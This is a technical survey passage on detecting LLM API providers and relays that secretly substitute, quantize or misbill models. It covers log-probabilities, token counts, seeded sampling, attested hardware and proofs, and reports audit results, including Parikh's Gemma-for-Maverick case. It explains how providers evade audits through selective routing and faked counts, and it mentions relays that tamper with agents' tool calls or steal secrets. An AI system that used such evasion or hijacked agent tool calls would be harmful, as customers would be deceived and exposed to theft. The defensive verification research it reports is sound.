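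Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The test can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware.

To check whether a provider is serving the model it claims, rather than whether the model has changed, an auditor can compare the API's log-probabilities with those from a private copy of the weights. Cai and colleagues did this across two serving programs and two types of GPU, and found differences within the first 20 tokens even when the model was the same. They consider log-probabilities the strongest software-only evidence, but not accurate enough to be conclusive.

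If a model's internal vectors have $d$ components, its score vectors all lie in a $d$-dimensional space. An auditor with the complete set of log-probabilities could reconstruct that space and use it as a signature of the model. Cai and colleagues call this impractical because no well-known provider returns the complete set.

Many providers return no log-probabilities. Of the 11 that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four, including Anthropic and Mistral, returned none, and two returned only the chosen token's. Later that year, Chauvin and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter. A provider can also make checking log-probabilities more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject one-token requests of this kind for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter and to require at least 16 tokens of output.

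A provider can defeat the one-letter test with selective routing. Few customers send "x" and ask for the log-probabilities of one token, so the provider could easily recognize such requests and send them to the genuine model or return stored numbers.

A customer could instead collect log-probabilities with ordinary answers and check them later against a private copy of the claimed model. To pass, a provider using a substitute would have to run each finished answer through the claimed model to get the correct log-probabilities. This takes less computing time than generating the answer with that model, because a model can process many tokens at once but has to generate them one by one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference in throughput at three to five times. Correct log-probabilities therefore show that someone ran the claimed model on the text, but not that the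 model wrote it.

### Billed token counts

API responses also report how many tokens the model read, because providers charge by the token. Different model families usually split text into tokens with different programs, called tokenizers, so the same paragraph can have different token counts.

The billed count for a message $x$ is

$$B(x)=n(x)+h$$

where $n(x)$ is the length of the message under the model's tokenizer and $h$ is the length of everything the provider adds, including any hidden prompt. Suppose the auditor subtracts a reference model's count for the same message. If the two models share a tokenizer, $n(x)$ cancels and the difference is the same for every message. If they don't, the difference changes with the text.

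Some of the messages have to be long. Xi compared Ox Alpha, the anonymous model that turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, with several candidates. The table shows how many more tokens Ox Alpha reported than each candidate.

| Candidate | Three short messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

On short messages alone, all four models looked like plausible matches. Across all the messages, only GLM-5.3 of the four kept a constant difference in token count, which suggests a shared tokenizer and about 75 tokens of added text. The older GLM-5.2 also passed because it has the same tokenizer. Token counts can identify a model family but can't distinguish its versions or reveal a quantized copy.

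For an open model, the auditor can calculate the expected token count without a reference service because the developer publishes the chat template, the standard text and markers that surround each message. Wang and colleagues compared 75 services on OpenRouter with the official templates and found that 44% deviated. Nine had a constant surplus of between 1 and 25 tokens. A one-token surplus is too small to contain much of a prompt. Other services billed fewer tokens than expected or gave counts that varied. None of these deviations alone shows that the provider changed the model.

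Parikh instead compared each service with other hosts of the same model. Nineteen of the 95 services billed more tokens than their peers, but the one-word answers from 15 of those 19 matched the claimed model. One host of Kimi K2.5 billed 19 extra tokens, but only one when Parikh sent his own system prompt. The host was apparently adding a default prompt that a customer's prompt replaces.

Some surpluses are much larger. The question "What is today's date?" was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. The surplus was the same for every message, and most of it was read from a cache after the first request, so the added text must have been identical each time. Parikh sent these requests through OpenRouter and couldn't tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added the text.

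The method's main limit is that it can't detect text that the provider adds without billing for it. On the same question, GPT-5.5 and three earlier OpenAI models gave the correct date in both attempts, with only 11 tokens billed. GPT-5.6 didn't give the correct date, also with 11 tokens billed. Something had supplied the date to the other four models without adding to the bill. The surplus of billed tokens is therefore only a minimum for how much text the provider has added.

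Every response includes a token count, so a customer can run this check on ordinary requests without special probes. However, the count is easy to fake, because a tokenizer is a small program and a provider can report the claimed model's count whichever model answers. Token counts helped to expose the service that was selling Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick only because its provider hadn't disguised them. A correct count is therefore weak evidence that the claimed model answered, though a wrong one is still useful evidence of substitution.

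Signed records would make the counts harder to deny later. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) presents a system in which the provider signs a receipt for each call and an auditor matches every charge to a receipt and to the user's signed authorization. Serving requests this way adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to the model's own work. A signature shows who issued a number but doesn't by itself prove that the number is correct.

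### Tokens checked against a shared seed

The random numbers that a server uses to choose tokens come from a formula, and the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same sequence. An auditor who knows the seed and has the model's weights can work out which token the server should have chosen at every step.

Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called Token-DiFR. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number $g_i$ to each token's score $z_i$ and taking the highest total:

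$$\hat t=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+T g_i)$$

The random numbers follow a distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, that makes each token win exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The auditor recomputes the totals and measures how far the service's token $t^*$ falls short of the winner:

$$\delta=(z_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(z_{t^*}+T g_{t^*})$$

Suppose the scores for "blue", "green" and "teal" are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces random numbers of 0.1, 1.9 and 0.4. The totals are −0.26, 0.29 and −1.90, so the genuine model should answer "green". If the service answered "blue", $\delta$ is 0.55, which is more than rounding would normally cause. A "blue" answer would be unremarkable in a test without the seed, because the model gives it 70% of the time.

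In experiments with three open models, more than 98% of an honest service's tokens matched the auditor's exactly. The method separated 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that it detects 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens, whereas the rank test described earlier almost never detected them. It needs only one pass through the model per answer, instead of 100 reference answers per prompt.

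Shared seeds also make imitation much harder. In one experiment, the researchers adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its text was, on average, as probable under the genuine model as the genuine model's own text. This defeated a test based on average probability, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy. Token-DiFR was weaker when the researchers accepted several types of GPU as honest, and for the largest model it then couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

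The method requires the provider to let customers set the seed and to disclose how it chooses tokens. Some open serving software, such as vLLM, already accepts a seed with each request. The auditor also needs the weights, so customers can't use the method on closed models. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

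At temperature zero, the random numbers have no effect, so an auditor can check an open model today without the provider's help. But a provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero and use the substitute for the rest.

If a customer sets seeds on its ordinary requests, the method can still work under selective routing, because the customer can recompute a random sample of its own past answers. Having only one answer per request is much less of a problem here than in tests without a seed, since one long answer provides hundreds of tokens to check. Setting a seed has to be routine, however, because if only auditors do it, the provider can tell which requests to treat honestly.

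### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner can't read or alter. It lets a customer check which software and weights a remote machine is running. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a language-model service this way:

1. The processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory. A GPU with the same kind of protection joins through a secure channel.
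2. During start-up, the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the core of the operating system and its start-up files. Those files include a program that verifies the disk, so the measurement indirectly covers the serving software too.
3. The serving software hashes the model's weights and checks that the hash is the right one for the model's name.
4. The software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private key inside the protected machine.
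5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with one calculated from the published serving software. It must also confirm that its encrypted connection uses the protected machine's key. Anyone can compute the hash of an open model's published weights, but for a closed model the hash can show only that the developer is still using the same file.

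The attestation report describes only one machine, so a provider could keep one attested machine that runs the advertised model for auditors and answer everyone else from ordinary servers running the substitute. A successful test would then prove only that the attested machine exists. To prevent this, the customer's software has to require the attested key on every connection and reject any response that arrives another way. The provider then gains nothing by recognising a test, because ordinary requests need the same proof.

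If the customer buys through a relay, the connection must be encrypted all the way to the attested machine. Otherwise, the relay could read and replace the answers without the check detecting it. The software on the attested machine must also be public, because it could otherwise forward each request to a cheaper model elsewhere.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost for Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

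| | Without protection | With protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |

They argue that the last row matters most to providers, which serve many customers at once and charge by the token. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, cite a higher figure of about 20% for the same type of GPU. They consider the hardware a bigger obstacle, since only certain Nvidia GPUs have this protection and many providers use other chips, such as Google's TPUs. The customer also has to trust the manufacturer, because every report's authenticity depends on the manufacturer's key.

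### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can verify mathematically which model produced an answer, so the user doesn't have to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a digest and fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, the provider supplies a proof that those weights produced it. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation, and the weights stay secret, so the method suits closed models.

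Producing the proofs is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. By one extrapolation from the zkLLM figure, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Guo and colleagues add that such systems require integer arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs.

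In the IMMACULATE system, the auditor asks for proofs of only a few answers. The provider commits to the full-precision weights in advance, and to the scores behind every token as it generates each answer. The auditor sends requests that resemble ordinary ones and demands proofs only after the answers arrive, when the provider can no longer change the scores.

An honest provider's scores differ slightly from the full-precision model's because of rounding, so the proof can't require an exact match. Instead, it establishes how far apart the two sets of scores are at each step when the full-precision model is run on the answer's tokens. A different model tends to produce larger distances, and lower precision makes them vary more. The check also covers a provider that bills for reasoning tokens the model never produced, which an auditor can't detect from the text when the reasoning is hidden.

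The number of proofs an auditor needs depends on how often the provider cheats, and hardly at all on how many customers it has. The calculation is the same as for random substitution when the claimed model never gives tells. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and proofs expose 1% of the bad answers, with no false alarms, the auditor needs proofs for about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching it. That would add very little load to a service that handles billions of requests a day, though it might be noticeable for a small host. Guo and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1% in their prototype.

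This calculation assumes that the provider can't distinguish the auditor from other users. If it recognised nine in ten of the auditor's requests and answered those honestly, the number would rise to about 30,000. The proofs make each check more reliable but don't hide which requests are checks. One remedy would be to let any customer demand a proof of any past answer. The provider would then have to treat every request as a possible audit, and it would need to limit these demands so that customers couldn't overwhelm it.

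## What audits of live services have found

Auditors of live services couldn't use attested hardware or proofs because the providers weren't taking part. Instead, they compared answers, and sometimes billing data, with what the claimed model should produce. In the larger audits, the share of services that failed ranged from 4% to 46%.

In an early audit in 2024, Gao and colleagues used Model Equality Testing to compare 31 commercial Llama services with the weights Meta had published, and 11 differed. The test can't show what had changed, though Wang and colleagues describe the 11 as having silently drifted. It accepted 32-bit and 16-bit weights, so an 8-bit copy could fail. A host that added a short system prompt could also fail, as Wang and colleagues' experiments later showed. Nobody knows how many of the 11 services ran another model.

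### Relays that resell closed models

Later audits examined relays, services that resell access to official models, including in regions where the developers don't offer it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these services, which they call shadow APIs, in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They searched the code behind conference papers and found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three popular shadow APIs, for a total of 24 combinations.

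LLMmap's best match differed from the advertised model at 11 of the 24 (45.83%). Two of the three relays sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Four of the 11 mismatches fit deliberate fraud less well, because the best match was a newer or larger model from the same family, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A relay usually has little reason to make that swap, so LLMmap may have confused related models. LLMmap named all eight official services correctly in this study, but when *KBF* varied the prompts and temperature, LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine services in 19 of 30 trials.

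The study found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's API, but only about 37% through each of the three relays. Yet LLMmap matched the claimed model at all three. The relays' scores were within a percentage point of each other, which hints at a shared cause, such as a common supplier or a setting that all three handled differently from Google. Such low accuracy would be bad for customers with medical questions whatever the cause, but it doesn't establish that the relays swapped the model.

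In another case, the two kinds of evidence agreed. One relay's version of DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 39 points lower than the original on competition maths, and LLMmap identified it as DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial relays with 55 questions on maths, science, recent events and geography. They asked each question five times and trained a classifier to predict whether each answer came from the claimed model. The classifier identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 API as GPT-5. Among the nine relays that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97% and was below 50% for three of them.

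One relay had a share of 48%, which could mean that it used a substitute for about half its requests. But the classifier uses features such as the length and format of an answer, which a hidden prompt or a different reasoning setting could also change. In a memory test over five long conversations, the same relay's GPT-4o recalled earlier details at six of 15 checkpoints, compared with all 15 on the official API. Lin and colleagues suggest that the relay either used a weaker model or silently truncated the conversations.

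*KBF* tested 28 services on six relay platforms against its records of factual answers and flagged seven, six for Claude models and one for GLM-4.7. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed on every platform that offered them. On one platform, Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the record on 47.9% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 43.8%, compared with 4.3% and 1.3% for the genuine models. The same platform's GPT-5.4 matched its record almost perfectly, so a relay can pass on one model and fail on another.

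Some platforms sell the same Claude model at a low and a higher price, which allows a more direct comparison. Among seven such platforms, *KBF* flagged the cheap version of Opus on five and the expensive version on one. It flagged the cheap version of Sonnet on two and the expensive version on one.

*What the Middleman Delivers*, from November 2026, also found more failures among cheap services. The researchers asked 20 relays 25 questions, five times each, and compared the share of correct answers with the official API's. They tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, depending on what each relay offered. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the developer and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if price made no difference. The worst relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, against 100%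 for the official API.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Five combinations lost their flag and two gained one. One relay's Astra was as accurate as the official model in the first round but 25 points worse in the second. Another went from 24 points worse to three points worse. Changes that large probably reflect something the relay did, but the researchers didn't measure how often a result would change by chance when the service stayed the same.

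Audits also found billing discrepancies. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. At one of the five, the researchers could check the account balance and confirmed that they had paid for the extra tokens. Lin and colleagues found a relay that charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied. Their classifier accepted 90% of the relay's answers as GPT-4o's, so a relay can evidently overcharge without changing the model.

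According to Zhang and colleagues, who developed IRIS, a larger 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues covered 428 relays. Liu and colleagues looked for a different kind of misconduct, so their survey doesn't provide a rate of model substitution. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), they found relays that could manipulate the tool calls of coding agents or steal secrets such as passwords.

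### Hosts of open models

A host of an open model can use the developer's published weights for free, and an auditor can compare several hosts of the same model. IRIS found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to quantization and to the software that does the arithmetic. This result can't be read as a 93% substitution rate, because a difference between two hosts doesn't show which one departs from the original, and a single unusual host makes every pair that includes it look different.

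Wang and colleagues scanned the token counts of 75 services and found that 44% deviated from the official chat template, but this figure isn't a substitution rate. They also compared nine services with local copies of the claimed models, using three tests on each. Model Equality Testing flagged eight services as different from the local copies, the rank test flagged seven, and their own tool-choice test flagged two.

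No service passed all three tests, and two failed all three. One of the two, a Llama 3.2 3B service, billed for 25 unexplained input tokens, so a hidden prompt might explain its result. The other, a Mistral Nemo service, showed no extra tokens, so an added prompt is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues had no independent way to check what either service was running.

### Parikh's audit of 96 services

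Parikh's audit of October 2026 is the most informative, because he followed up each mismatch until he found a likely cause or ran out of evidence. He sent each of his 96 one-word questions four times to each of 104 services on OpenRouter, and turned off automatic switching between hosts. He couldn't score eight services because they returned no data or their claimed model wasn't among his 94 profiles. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost \$7.20.

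Of the remaining 96 services, which covered 13 open models, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. The table shows the other four. The margin is the claimed model's score per question minus the highest score per question among the other models. It is positive for a match, and its median among the 92 was +1.6.

| Claimed model | Best match | Rank of claimed model | Margin | Parikh's conclusion |
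|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91st of 94 | −7.0 | Gemma 4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5th | −2.4 | Unresolved |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2nd | −0.9 | Probably reasoning turned off |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4th | −0.25 | Unresolved |

**Llama 4 Maverick.** The evidence points to Gemma. The model's one-word answers matched Gemma 4's again when Parikh repeated the test four days later, with and without a system prompt. The model also usually gave its name as Gemma 4, and all three times it was asked about its instructions, it replied that Google had trained it.

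The third piece of evidence is the number of input tokens billed. Parikh sent three different messages, and the service charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Hosts that openly sell Gemma 4 charged for the same numbers, while other hosts of Maverick charged for 15, 40 and 21. The service's counts were higher than Maverick's by 5, 3 and 3. A hidden prompt would have added the same number of tokens each time, so the service was almost certainly using another tokenizer.

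Parikh reported the finding to the provider and to OpenRouter on 14 October. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick and didn't address the token counts. Quantization can't explain the counts, because an 8-bit copy uses the same tokenizer as the original. OpenRouter reproduced them the next day, and by 20 October the service had disappeared from its list. The evidence for a substitution is strong, but it doesn't rule out that someone connected the wrong model by mistake. Customers had no reason to suspect the service from its price of \$0.85 per million output tokens, which was between the two genuine services' prices of \$0.65 and \$1.00.

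**Kimi K2.5** normally reasons before it answers, and the other hosts' copies did so on every request. The mismatched service never did, and its typical answer was three tokens long. The model also looked like the older Kimi K2 at other hosts when Parikh turned its reasoning off, so a changed setting is enough to explain the mismatch. A host that served Kimi K2 under the newer name would give the same result. In either case, a customer who expected a reasoning model would have reason to complain.

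The best match for the service offered as DeepSeek V4 Flash was Qwen 3.8 27B in the audit but Grok 4.5 in both later runs, so neither identification is reliable. DeepSeek V4 Flash itself ranked fourth in the audit, then seventh and ninth in the later runs. The service used 2,100 to 3,800 reasoning tokens on simple questions, compared with 42 to 485 at another host. Its reasoning text included a quoted instruction that it was "trained by Google" and a discussion of whether it could call itself Gemma.

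Other evidence favours the claimed model. The final replies named DeepSeek, and the token counts fitted DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a fixed 79 tokens. Two matching hosts had the same 79 extra tokens, so the added text alone probably doesn't explain the mismatch. Models also invent instructions they were never given. Parikh thinks the evidence points away from the claimed weights but doesn't say what the service was running. It might have been a modified copy or a model missing from his profiles.

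For **Mistral Small 3.2**, the mismatched service was Mistral's own API, which may have been serving a newer release under the old name or adding a short prompt. The checks that exposed Gemma can't distinguish the two releases. They share a tokenizer and chat template, so their bills look the same, and the service's answer that it was made by Mistral AI fits both.

### Why the rates differ so much

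| Audit | What the auditors checked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 Llama services | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 24 services at three relays | 11 (46%) |
| *KBF* | 28 services at six relays | 7 (25%) |
| *What the Middleman Delivers* | 20 relays, with one or two models each | 9 (45%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 open-model services, three tests | 2 to 8 (22% to 89%) |
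| Parikh, identification | 96 open-model services | 4 (4%) |
| Parikh, comparison with other hosts | 95 open-model services | 22 (23%) |

Part of the difference comes from the kind of service. A host of an open model can save only on computing, whereas a relay that resells a closed model pays for every genuine answer, so it often has more to gain from a swap. *KBF* and *What the Middleman Delivers* suggest that cheap relays are the riskiest. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that price didn't predict how much accuracy fell at the three relays they tested, some of which charged the official price or more for models that failed.

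None of the samples was random, so neither 46% nor 45% is an estimate for all relays. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose popular relays, and *What the Middleman Delivers* deliberately included ten cheap ones and excluded any that accepted only cryptocurrency. In the 45% figure, a relay counts as failing if either model fails. Of the 36 combinations of relay and model, 14 (39%) failed.

The test's sensitivity can matter just as much. Parikh's last two rows use the same answers, but four services failed when he checked which of 94 models fitted best, and 22 failed when he checked whether a service differed measurably from other hosts of the same model. Of those 22, 18 still resembled the claimed model more than any other, and some differed only in how often they reasoned. The results of Wang and colleagues' three tests differed even more, on the same nine services.

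The auditor also has to decide whether a changed configuration counts as a failure. Parikh found one well-supported case in 96 under the strictest definition of substitution, four when every service that failed to match its claim is counted, and 22 when every measurable difference is counted. Only the first figure is clear evidence that a customer received another company's model. Most of the other audits didn't gather enough evidence to separate substitution from other differences, so their rates are best read as the share of services that need an explanation.

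### Why a pass is weaker than a failure

None of these audits can rule out selective routing. Parikh's questions were public, so the 92 matches could include hosts that recognised them, though nothing suggests that any did. A host that used a substitute for only a small share of requests would probably also have matched, because he chose the model that best fit all the answers together.

A dishonest provider has a reason to fake a pass but no reason to fake a failure. If 10% of services substitute models, and an audit flags 95% of those and 2% of honest services, a pass lowers the probability of substitution from 10% to 0.6% and a failure raises it to 84%. If half of the substituting services recognise the audit and answer it with the genuine model, a pass lowers the probability only to 5.5%, about ten times as high as without this evasion. A failure still raises it to 73%.

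The 2% in this example must include honest services that fail because of a hidden prompt, a different reasoning setting or permitted quantization. If those raised the figure to 20%, only 35% of failures would be substitutions, even if no provider evaded the audit. The follow-up in Parikh's Maverick case matters so much because the token counts ruled out the innocent explanations that the answers alone had left open.
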